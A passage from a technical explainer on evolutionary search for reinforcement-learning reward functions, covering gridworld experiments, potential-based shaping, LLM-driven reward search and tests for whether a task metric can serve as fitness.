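# Evolving reward functions against a task metric, and what to do when no single metric exists

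## What evolutionary reward search is

Evolutionary reward search designs reward functions for reinforcement learning by automatic trial and selection. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving a number after each action. The reward function is the rule that sets those numbers, and the agent learns to maximize their total over time. Usually a person writes the rule, trains an agent on it, watches what the agent does and revises the rule. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% reported using trial and error for their most recent reward function. An evolutionary search automates this cycle. It proposes many candidate reward functions, trains an agent on each, scores the trained agents with a separate measure of success, and builds new candidates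 from the reward functions whose agents scored well.

*The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) distinguishes the problem of finding a good reward from the "RL problem" of learning efficiently from a reward one already has. Evolutionary search tries to solve the first problem, but it takes a lot of compute because it has to solve the RL problem again for every candidate reward.

### A grid with food and water

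In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) devised a toy world called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with walls that block some moves. One corner holds food and another holds water. At each time step, the agent takes one of six actions: moving north, south, east or west, eating, or drinking. Eating works only on the food square, and only if the agent is not thirsty. It relieves hunger for one time step. After the agent drinks, thirst has a 10% chance of returning at each later step.

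The *state* is whatever about the present moment bears on what happens next: here, the agent's square, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, for every state and action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. "If thirsty, go to the water and drink; otherwise go to the food and eat" is a policy, and a good one. A *rollout* is one recorded run of a policy, state by state and action by action, for 200 steps in the version that Booth and colleagues use. (Much of the literature has "trajectory" or "history" for the same thing.)

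The agent starts without a useful policy. In the original experiments it acquires one by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates the total reward that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 takes one per cent off for each step of delay, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. After each action the algorithm corrects one entry:

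$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is the state it has reached, and the "max" term is the highest estimate available from that state. The small number $\alpha$ sets how far a single experience shifts the entry. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but it occasionally acts at random, which is how it first finds food. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network, but reward plays the same part in their training, and the agent still learns what people want from it only through $r$.

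### Why there are two functions

The designer of this world wants the agent fed as much of the time as possible. Booth and colleagues turn this goal into a task metric, a number computed from a rollout, by counting the steps out of 200 on which the agent is not hungry. The metric does not include thirst. One could use the same count as the reward, giving the agent one point for each step without hunger and zero otherwise. This reward would be *sparse*, because the agent would wander and receive only zeros until it happened to choose "eat" on the food square while not thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on their grid, and the best one was quite different from this count.

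| State | Adds to the task metric | Best reward function of Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that learns from the rewards in the right-hand column gets guidance before its first meal, because a drink raises its reward from −0.05 to −0.01 per step. Such a reward is called *dense*. A person would not write this reward down from a description of the task, since it seems perverse for a fed and thirsty agent to earn twice as much as one that is fed and not thirsty.

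Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, put the contrast in general terms. A reward is immediate feedback to the agent. A metric grades a whole rollout in terms that a person can interpret, and thereby puts policies in order. One of their tasks is a simulated humanoid that should travel as far as possible. Distance is easy to measure but hard to learn from, because the humanoid must first stumble on some way of covering ground. Distance also leaves the manner of travel open, and the humanoid may run with flailing arms or roll along the floor. So practitioners add terms for energy spent or for an upright torso, and then tune the weights. (A search that ranks candidates by distance alone has no defence against the rolling humanoid either.)

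The reward can differ from the metric even when everyone agrees on the metric. In the team battle game Dota 2, the metric is winning, but OpenAI trained its agent on a weighted sum of many signals from the game. Mathewson reports that when the company rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower and plateaued for a while in the middle.

If agents had unlimited experience, memory and computing time, there would be little need for a second function, since they could be trained to maximise the designer's own measure perfectly. Because real agents are limited, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) point out in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, a designer may get closer to the behaviour they want by using a reward whose ideal policy differs from the ideal policy for the task. This goes further than classical reward shaping, where the designer adds bonus terms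 of a special "potential-based" form that can speed up learning and provably leave the best policy unchanged. An evolutionary search offers no such guarantee unless someone restricts its candidates to that form.

### The two loops

The search is one loop inside another. The *inner loop* is ordinary reinforcement learning. It takes one candidate reward function, starts a fresh agent, lets the agent act and collect the candidate's rewards, adjusts the policy as experience comes in, and stops after a set amount of training. Its output is a trained policy. The *outer loop* runs around it:

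1. Propose a set of candidate reward functions.
2. Run the inner loop on every candidate, with the same learning algorithm each time.
3. Record rollouts of each trained policy and compute a score from them, the candidate's *fitness*.
4. Keep some of the candidates, mostly those with high fitness, and drop the rest.
5. Make new candidates out of the ones that remain, and go back to step 2.
6. Stop when the budget of training runs is gone or a candidate is good enough, and return the best one.

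The agent in the inner loop never receives the fitness score. The outer loop can only change the reward function that the next agent learns from, and does not correct individual actions.

Step 3 can be done in different ways. Singh and colleagues count meals over the agent's whole lifetime, including the early period when it performs poorly, which favors rewards that help it learn quickly. Faust and colleagues average the metric over 50 rollouts of the trained policy. Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, score the best policy reached at any point in training. A candidate could well rank high under one of these rules and lower under another.

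### The reward design problem

Researchers call the task of the outer loop the *reward design problem*. It has four parts.

- The **world model** $M = (S, A, T)$ consists of the states, the actions and the transition function, which is to say the environment without any reward. Adding a reward function completes it into what the field calls a Markov decision process.
- The **space of reward functions** $\mathcal{R}$ contains every candidate that the search could propose. On the grid, Booth and colleagues let a reward function be four numbers, each from a list of nine, which makes 6,561 possibilities before they discard the obviously wrong ones. If candidates are computer programs the space is, for practical purposes, endless.
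- The **learning algorithm** $\mathcal{A}_M$, with all its settings, takes a reward function $R$ and returns a trained policy, $\pi_R$.
- The **fitness function** $F$ takes a rollout and returns a number.

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, and Li and colleagues state the goal in slightly different notation, which comes to this:

$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_R}\, F(\tau), \qquad \pi_R = \mathcal{A}_M(R)$$

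In words, $R^*$ is the reward function $R$ in $\mathcal{R}$ for which the expected value of $F(\tau)$ is largest, where $\tau$ is a rollout drawn from $\pi_R$, the policy that the learning algorithm returns when it trains on $R$ in the world $M$. The "arg max" means that the answer is the reward function itself, not its score. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many rollouts, which is needed because chance affects what the world does and often what the policy does.

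$R$ affects the score only through the policy it trains. Two reward functions that train identical policies therefore score the same, even if one gives much larger rewards. The discount factor is a setting of the learning algorithm and does not appear in the formula, so a meal late in a rollout adds as much to fitness as an early one.

An earlier and more general version averages over environments as well. On the grid, food and water can occupy the corners in twelve ways, and a reward function is good only if fresh agents do well across all of them. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe "two (nested) searches". The search for a reward function captures what is true in every environment, such as that thirst prevents eating, while the agent learns what is specific to its own environment, such as which corner has the water.

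Singh and colleagues also point out that if $\mathcal{R}$ includes the reward function whose reward is the fitness itself, then $R^{*}$ cannot have lower expected fitness than that function, because $R^{*}$ is the maximum over $\mathcal{R}$. However, a search with a limited budget and noisy scores may stop well short of $R^{*}$. They say they care about reward functions that do better than others, not about absolute optimality.

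### Evolution in the outer loop

Singh and colleagues had a computer try a few thousand sets of four numbers one after another. But nobody can list all the programs that might serve as a reward function, so a larger search needs a way to decide what to try next, and evolutionary algorithms use one modeled on breeding.

The *population* is the set of candidates the search holds at one time, and each round of the outer loop produces a new *generation*. *Selection* determines which candidates survive and which become parents. It is based on fitness, but often uses a weighted lottery so that weaker candidates still have some chance of offspring. *Mutation* makes a new candidate by changing one parent. On the grid, it might replace the −0.01 in the table above with 0; in a program, it might alter a constant, rewrite a term or add a new one. *Crossover* combines two parents, for instance by taking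 the values for the hungry states from one and those for the fed states from the other. It can bring together strengths that arose in separate lineages, whereas with mutation alone a single lineage would have to develop them all.

Evolutionary reward search keeps a population of candidates, instead of only improving the current leader, to reduce the risk of premature convergence. If every new candidate descends from an early leader, the search may end up with a polished version of a mediocre idea. Hazra and colleagues go further and maintain several separate populations, with occasional migration between them.

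Researchers use the word "evolutionary" for different kinds of reward search. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a search in which only the best candidate of each round has offspring, and Hazra and colleagues don't consider that search evolutionary for this reason. Faust and colleagues write of "evolving" rewards, but they choose the next candidate with a statistical model of past scores and use no crossover. The disagreement is about steps 4 and 5, and the rest of the outer loop is the same in all of them.

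### Why the outer loop normally has no gradient

Most machine learning improves a system by following a gradient, a list of slopes that shows which way to move each adjustable number and how strongly the score would respond. A gradient of fitness with respect to the reward function would make breeding unnecessary, but the outer loop usually doesn't have one. Fitness may come from human judgements, which have no formula to differentiate, and this is the reason Hazra and colleagues give. Li and colleagues stress that the only way to learn a reward function's score is to carry out an entire training run. And when candidates are programs, small numerical changes can alter only their constants, so they can't add a thirst penalty to a program that lacks one. The outer loop therefore treats training and scoring as a black box that takes in a reward function and returns a number.

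"Normally" is the right word, because there are exceptions. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, worked with an agent that does not learn a policy but plans a few steps ahead, using a reward function with adjustable weights. The planning procedure is differentiable almost everywhere, so one can calculate how a small change in a weight alters the agent's behaviour. Zheng and colleagues extended the idea to agents that do learn, provided they learn by policy gradient, that is, by nudging the policy's own parameters uphill. Their calculation is an application of the chain rule:

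$$\nabla_{\eta} J = \nabla_{\theta'} J \; \nabla_{\eta}\theta'$$

$J$ is the return the designer cares about, $\eta$ is the parameters of the reward function, and $\theta'$ is the parameters of the policy just after one update. The right-hand factor measures how the reward function affected that update, and the left-hand factor measures whether the effect improved $J$. The method differentiates through a single learning step, whereas an evolutionary search uses the result of the whole run. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that such updates require the gradient of the policy, which limits them to policy-gradient agents, and derives a simplified update without that restriction. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several other "bi-level" methods of this kind.

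These exceptions suggest that the lack of a formula for the score is the lesser obstacle. Zheng and colleagues used Atari game scores, which, like a person's opinion, can't be differentiated, and estimated the gradient from samples of play. Their method also needed a score for every stretch of play and a reward function of fixed form with adjustable numbers. A search over free-form programs that gets one score at the end of each training run has neither.

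### A short history

The idea appeared before the name, in Ackley and Littman's *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992), which simulated populations whose members inherited the evaluations that guided their learning. Singh, Lewis and Barto stated it formally in a 2009 paper and, with Sorg, in a longer 2010 article. They mainly wanted to know why animals find play and exploration rewarding, and did not offer the search for practical use. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as a practical tool and replaced exhaustive search with genetic programming, which breeds small computer programs. Niekum, Barto and Spector presented the same approach in a journal article, *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010). Faust and colleagues later applied automatic search to the weights of standard robotics rewards.

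From 2023, language models took over writing the reward functions. In *Eureka*, the model reads the environment's source code and writes reward functions as Python programs. In *REvolve*, it also carries out mutation and crossover, and human preferences determine fitness. In both, a fixed script still selects which earlier candidates the model sees. In 2026, Li and colleagues removed most of that script. Their language-model agent has the full record of past candidates, scores, training curves and error messages in its workspace. It chooses what to consult, keeps notes and writes the next batch. A simple external schedule still determines when it refines the best candidate and when it starts afresh. The program that trains and scores the candidates runs outside the agent's environment, so the agent's tools cannot call it.

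## Deciding whether to search for a reward at all

A designer who has a task metric could use it as the reward and skip the search. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, accept that measures such as success rate and movement speed can serve directly as rewards, although agents often have trouble learning from them. Still, training on the metric takes one run, or a handful with different random seeds, while a search takes dozens or hundreds. It also means that the agent learns to maximise exactly what the designer measures. A search is worthwhile only if the reward it finds produces an agent that scores higher on the metric than one trained on the metric itself. That can happen, and Singh and colleagues built a small world that shows why.

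### Food in boxes

The world is a six-by-six grid, with walls that split it into four rooms joined by gaps. Two boxes stay in two of the four corners for an agent's whole life. A closed box always holds food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one time step and then fully open, at which point the food escapes. The agent must therefore eat on the step right after it opens the box. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. A meal again relieves hunger for one step. Fitness is the number of meals in a lifetime.

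The agent learns by Q-learning, as in the world of food and water. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every combination of hunger and box state (open, half-open or closed) and ignores where the agent stands. In the *constant* condition, the agent lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes hold food throughout. In the *step* condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000, so no agent can score anything until halfway through its life.

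Training on the metric corresponds here to what Singh and colleagues call a *fitness-based reward*. It has one value for every fed state and a lower value for every hungry state, and it ignores the boxes. The best such function used 0.7 and −0.005 in the constant condition, and 0.5 and −0.01 in the step condition. In both conditions another reward function produced more meals:

| State | Best reward, constant condition | Best reward, step condition |
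|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Singh and colleagues tried a coarse set of learning rates and exploration rates with every reward function and scored each function at its best combination, so poor tuning does not explain why the fitness-based reward did worse.

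When the agent is hungry, the winning functions give the highest reward when a box is half-open, which is the moment after the agent has opened it. Opening a box adds nothing to fitness itself, but the agent must do it before every meal, wherever the boxes stand, so an agent rewarded for it can learn the way to the boxes before it has ever eaten. The effect is clearest in the step condition, where there is no food during the first half and the fitness-based reward is −0.01 whatever the agent does. The winning function gives −0.01 when a box is half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent spends those 10,000 steps practising the route and is ready to eat when food appears.

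Eating also earns an agent more reward when the other box is open. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and walking between the boxes takes fewer than ten on average, so an agent usually does best by going back and forth and eating from both. Agents with the winning reward did this, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

Some of the 54,000 functions led agents to keep both boxes open even longer than the winner did, but those agents ate less because they went on opening boxes without taking the time to eat. The reward for opening must be large enough for the agent to learn the route and small enough that eating is still worth a step, and I doubt anyone would guess the right balance from a description of the task. The food-and-water world had a similarly narrow optimum. Every function that beat the fitness-based ones there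 penalized a hungry agent for also being thirsty, but Singh and colleagues report that only a small range of penalties, with its peak at 0.04, did better than no penalty.

One part of the gain needs no search. Singh and colleagues also tested a "simple" fitness-based reward, whose lower value is exactly zero, and in both worlds it did far worse than the winner. They suspect the starting values of the Q-table. The table begins with entries close to zero. If each hungry step costs a little, the entries for actions the agent has tried soon turn negative, the untried ones look better by comparison, and the agent works through them. With a reward of zero, nothing pushes it towards what it hasn't tried. A designer can therefore subtract a small constant from the metric before concluding that the metric is too hard to learn from. (This is safe in a world that never ends. Where a crash ends the episode,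 a penalty on every step can make crashing early attractive.)

### The gain comes from the agent's limits

An agent with unlimited time and memory would need no reward other than the designer's goal. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) generalizes this, claiming that a different reward helps because the agent is limited, and that which reward helps depends on how the agent is limited.

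They tested the claim by varying one limit at a time. In their first experiment an agent lives on a three-by-three grid of dead-end corridors, and a worm sits at the end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent plans by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it needs eight steps to foresee a meal. If it looks less far, it sometimes sees no reward in any direction and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues let the reward include a bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently in its current position:

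$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E(s)$ is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a)$ is the number of steps since the agent last took action $a$ in state $s$. The search chooses the weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$. Setting $\beta_E = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0$ gives the designer's own measure.

At a planning depth of zero the agent doesn't plan, so no reward can help it. At a depth of eight or more, the designer's measure already produces the best behaviour. At depths in between, the searched reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern elsewhere, with the largest benefit for agents that are limited to some intermediate degree.

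In a harsher version of the corridors, the agent can't see the worm until it stands on it. The agent can plan as far ahead as it likes, but it has no memory of where it has already looked, and its model of the world wrongly predicts food where it found food before. Singh and colleagues report that with the fitness-based reward, the agent got stuck and ate 1.1 worms per lifetime of 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best searched reward, which put most of its weight on the recency bonus, the agent ate 408.7. More training would not have helped the fitness-based agent, because it lacked information.

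That suggests repairing the agent instead. Sorg and colleagues included a reference agent that keeps track of where the worm might be, and it ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the memoryless agent with the searched reward. Where a designer can add the missing memory, doing so is better than searching for a reward. But changing the reward can also help more than improving the agent. In *acrobot*, a standard problem in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm until the tip rises above a line, the designer measures the number of steps taken. A reward for the height of the tip, less a small constant, helped at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest, and from many starting points it helped more than a change of resolution would have.

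A new task does not always need its own search. Sorg and colleagues swapped the winning rewards between two other grid worlds with different obstacles, and each reward did well in the other's world. A single reward with rounded weights also did well in both. These rewards were built from general features, such as how badly the agent's model predicts a place, which may be why they worked with rough values when the thirst penalty did not.

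### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

A designer who finds the metric too sparse can also keep it and add a bonus, but the agent may then learn to collect the bonus instead of doing the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates this with a bicycle on a short line of positions that leads to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so the pair earns 1. Without discounting, a cyclist who goes forward and back forever collects more than one who reaches the goal. Klassen also quotes a case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the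 starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, established which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and adds to each move from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

$$B(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. If the potential rises by 3 with each position on the cyclist's line, a move forward gains 3 and a move back loses 3. The pair costs 2 points, exactly as it did without a bonus, and circling has no appeal.

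The proof is short. Let $Q^{*}(s,a)$ be the highest total reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, under the original reward. With the bonus added, this quantity becomes

$$Q^{*}_{B}(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Every action available in state $s$ loses the same amount, so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a poor policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. They suggest estimating the potentials from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals the agent has reached.

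The guarantee limits what the bonus can do. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with such a bonus makes the same updates as an agent that has no bonus but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to each of its initial Q-values. The bonus is therefore a head start that experience gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues argue that this is too little for their agents. In the step condition, a head start for opening boxes could fade before the food arrives, and the agent that cannot see the worm needs an incentive to explore throughout its life.

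The reward functions that won those experiments do not have the safe form. An agent can collect the reward for a half-open box every time it opens one, and the agents that opened boxes without eating behaved much like the cyclist. The outer loop protected Singh and colleagues because it counts only meals, so it gave low rankings to the functions that produced this behavior. With a potential, the protection comes from the mathematics and requires no other training runs.

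Newer methods can obtain a dense reward without a search. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) trains a classifier to tell successful episodes from failed ones and rewards the agent for visiting the states and taking the actions typical of success. The method provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and it sped up the fine-tuning of robot policies in simulation and on real robots. However, it needs some successful episodes to learn from.

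### Where designed rewards have paid

The clearest recent case for searching comes from a comparison Li and colleagues published in September 2026. In ten of its tasks, two simulated robot hands must do things like stack blocks, open a bottle or throw an object from one hand to the other. The metric is success or failure, with no credit for coming close. When Li and colleagues used this metric as the reward, the trained policies succeeded in 1.4% of attempts on average, and in no more than 6% on any task. Six search methods found reward functions that, with the same learning algorithm and settings, produced policies with average success rates between 64% and 92%.

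Each of those searched scores is the best of up to 128 training runs, which inflates them somewhat, but picking the best run could hardly explain so large a gap. The lack of a hand-written dense reward in the results table matters more for the decision. The results show that these tasks need a dense reward and that a search can find one, but not that a search beats a reward an expert could write in an afternoon.

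Searches also fail where feedback is sparse. One method scored zero on one of the catching tasks. On a simulated power grid, where the score depends on keeping the supply going for four weeks, the best reward functions from four of the six methods did not get an agent through any of the 16 test scenarios.

On traffic signals, by contrast, all six methods finished at nearly the same level. The metric there is average vehicle delay, and the simulator provides delay feedback at every step. Li and colleagues plot the methods' progress as a gain over the environment's own reward but don't give a figure for it. In a further experiment on a corridor of eight signals, they report the performance lost by removing parts of their method as a share of its gain over that reward, so there was some gain on that network. The choice of search method mattered little on traffic, but it remains unclear whether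 any search was worth 128 training runs.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test because it compares agents trained on the same task at two sizes. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With only the task's own sparse reward, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time in a five-by-five room but 2.3% of the time in an eight-by-eight room, after the same number of training episodes. A language model then did a very small search, writing additional rewards and revising them up to three times after short trial runs. Success in the large room rose to 97.6%. In the small room, success could hardly improve, and a first draft without revisions lowered it to 85.3%. On another task, crossing a room with lava, the revised rewards averaged 54.4% success against 64.4% for the task's own reward, although the runs varied so much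 that the difference may be chance.

Whether a sparse reward is enough seems to depend on how often the agent succeeds before it has learned much. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions that earn more than the base reward, and argues that low density alone is not a reliable sign of a hard task. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a reward for success alone was sufficient on mazes, which the starting model already solved fairly often, but gave little signal on the puzzle game Sokoban, where the starting model almost never succeeded. The algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same problem, so it gets no signal when all of them fail.

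Whether a sparse reward is enough also depends on the model being trained. *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (2026) trained two language models to put the parts of a document back in order. Rewarding only perfect answers worked about as well as giving partial credit for one model, but much worse for the other. Sometimes a sparse reward only slows learning. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that received a fixed penalty per step and a large reward at the target orientation learned more slowly than one with a dense reward, but performed equally well by the end of training.

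### A rule for deciding

The designer should train on the metric first, and search for a reward only if the agent still falls short after repairs that take less compute. The first run should use the full training budget, a few random seeds and, where the task allows it, a small constant subtracted from the reward. If the score reaches the level the task requires, the designer can stop. If it is still rising at the end, a longer run is probably the better choice, since a search over 128 candidates uses as much training as one run 128 times as long. At the average times Li and colleagues report for their two-handed tasks, such a search would take about 50 to 290 hours per task if the candidates were trained one after another.

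If the score stays near zero, the rollouts are worth checking. If the agent lacks information or memory that the designer could supply, supplying it may do more than any reward. If the agent never succeeds by chance, a potential-based bonus or a dense reward from a similar task is worth trying for a few runs. A search makes sense when these fixes have failed, or when the agent has lasting limits, such as a short life or a missing sensor, and no one can say in advance which reward would make up for them. In either case, the designer needs a metric they trust, because a search that picks the best of a hundred agents by one metric will exploit any errors in it.

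## Checking that the task metric can serve as fitness

A metric is easy to use as fitness if it meets seven conditions. Most of the tests below take an afternoon or a few training runs.

### Seven conditions, with tests

1. **The metric is cheap to compute from rollouts.** Time the scoring of one trained policy and compare it with the time needed to train one. A formula over quantities that the simulator already tracks passes at once. A score that takes an expert's time does not, which is one reason that Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, give for searching without a metric.

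2. **The people affected accept it as one number.** Record a few policies that trade one good thing for another, such as speed for comfort, and ask each party separately to rank them. If the metric is a weighted sum, also re-score the same rollouts with other weights that someone could reasonably defend. If the order changes, the choice of weights is deciding the search.

3. **It covers what matters about the outcome.** Try to think of a rollout that would score well and that nobody would want. Then script it and see what it scores.

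4. **It separates weak candidates from one another early in the search.** Score the first batch of candidates, along with an untrained policy and one that does nothing, and count the ties. If nearly all of them sit at the lowest possible score, the first rounds of selection are a lottery.

5. **Its noise is small beside the differences it must detect.** Train several agents on the same reward function with different random seeds, and call the standard deviation of their scores $s$. If each of two candidates gets $n$ training runs, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of

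$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

   and a gap of less than about twice that could easily be luck. In *Eureka*, Ma and colleagues train each candidate once during the search, as do Li and colleagues. With $n = 1$, two candidates have to differ by about $2.8s$ before the gap means much.

6. **Neither the candidate reward nor the program proposing it can alter the score.** Take one saved policy, fix the random seed, and score it several times with a different candidate reward function loaded each time. The scores should be identical. The scoring code and the record of results should also sit where the proposing program cannot write to them.

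7. **It means the same in use as in simulation.** Score five or six policies of varying quality in the simulator and again in the real setting, or in the longest and most realistic simulation available. The two orders should match. A constant offset does little harm, because selection depends mainly on which candidate is ahead.

### Metrics with nothing to weigh

Success flags for robot hands come close to passing every test. Ma and colleagues print the formulas for 20 two-handed tasks. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the flag for passing an object from one hand to the other is

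$$F = \mathbf{1}[\,\text{dist} < 0.03\,]$$

where "dist" is the object's distance from its target. The formula costs almost nothing to compute, and few people would argue about whether a hand has caught an object. Averaged over many attempts, the flag becomes a success rate.

A success flag is least useful early in the search, because all candidates whose policies never succeed tie at zero. A flag can also fail to measure whether the robot did the task. In one of the 20 tasks, the robot should hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other and pour water into the bucket. The flag is $\mathbf{1}[\,|\text{bucket} - \text{spout}| < 0.05\,]$, which checks that the spout is close to the bucket but not that any water has come out, so a robot that held the kettle level against the bucket would pass.

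The nine tasks that come with the Isaac Gym simulator have more varied scores:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart; keep a ball on a table | Time before failure |
| Hover a quadcopter near a point | −(distance to the point) |
| Open a cabinet | $\mathbf{1}[\,\text{cabinet position} > 0.39\,]$ |
| Turn an object to a target orientation (two different hands) | Number of successes in a row, each $\mathbf{1}[\,\text{rotation error} < 0.1\,]$ |
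| Run as fast as possible (ant, humanoid) | Distance gained since the previous step |
| Follow a commanded velocity on four legs | −(linear velocity error + angular velocity error) |

Time and distance are the easiest of these to use because they need no weights and can rank even poor candidates. A pole that stays up for 40 steps scores higher than one that stays up for 30. The running score is just as simple, but it doesn't measure how the humanoid runs. Ma and colleagues trained a second humanoid with written human feedback on its gait and showed 20 people videos of both. A large majority preferred the second one, although it ran a little slower.

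The score for the four-legged robot adds an error in forward speed to an error in turning speed. The two errors have different units, so their relative weight depends on the units used, and nobody seems to have chosen that weight. Recording the turning error in degrees instead of radians would increase its weight 57-fold.

### Weights inside a single formula

A metric can return a single number and still contain a decision about what matters more. One of the two-handed tasks is to push two blocks to their goals. Ma and colleagues describe their hand metrics as uniformly binary, but this one is

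$$F = \mathbf{1}[L \le 0.1 \text{ and } R \le 0.1] + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[L \le 0.1 \text{ and } R > 0.1]$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the distances of the left and right blocks from their goals. A robot that delivers only the left block earns half a point, and one that delivers only the right block earns nothing. The task description gives no reason to prefer the left.

Hazra and colleagues wrote three metrics by hand for the automated version of their search. In one task, a robot hand has 400 steps to open a door. Their formula simplifies to

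$$F = \begin{cases} \dfrac{750 - \text{steps}}{700} & \text{if the door opens} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with 50 steps as the fastest time that counts. The quickest opening scores 1 and the slowest scores 0.5. This seems reasonable for a single rollout, but a search averages over many. A policy that always opens the door at the last moment then averages 0.5, and so does one that opens it at top speed half the time and fails the other half. Most people who need to get through the door would prefer the first policy, and a designer who agrees could raise the floor from 0.5 to 0.9.

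For the running humanoid, the score is the average forward speed over 1,000 steps if it stays upright throughout, and zero if it falls at any point:

$$F = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{1000}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{1000} v_t & \text{if it never falls} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A fall at step 10 and a fall at step 990 score the same, so this metric does poorly on early separation. Hazra and colleagues suspect that such sparse feedback limited their automated search on the humanoid and door tasks, and that the search improved more on driving because the driving metric gives denser feedback.

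The driving metric has the most parts. At each moment without a collision or a gross error, the car scores

$$\text{score}(v,d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{speed score}(v) + \text{distance score}(d)\big)$$

The speed score is 1 between 8 and 11.5 metres per second and falls outside that range. The distance score is 1 while the car is within half a metre of its intended line, and by the printed formula it reaches zero at one metre. A collision scores −1. Because the weights are equal, drifting a metre off the line lowers fitness as much as losing all the credit for speed. The metric separates candidates. Hazra and colleagues tried 17 sets of weights for an expert's reward function, and fitness ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, though some of that spread must be training noise.

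It does worse on coverage. The instructions to the language model ask for smooth driving, which the metric ignores. A larger gap appears in a test that Hazra and colleagues ran in heavier traffic, where the car should drive for 1,000 steps and a collision ends the run early:

| Driver | Fitness | Steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| Agent with the best reward from *REvolve* | 0.68 | 135 |
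| Agent with the best reward from *Eureka* | 0.57 | 99 |

The human's score and the better agent's differ by only 0.07, even though the human finished every run and the agent lasted about an eighth as long. The two agents' scores differ by 0.11, though neither came close to finishing. The score probably averages over only the steps the car drove, so a single −1 at the end of a 135-step run would lower it by little more than 0.01. A search that used this score as fitness would do little to favor cars that finish.

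Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their walking tasks. They score a robot by its error in following a commanded velocity, and when it falls, they add the full commanded speed to that error for every step it missed. A driving metric could likewise score each step the car didn't reach as zero.

### Putting a price on a blackout

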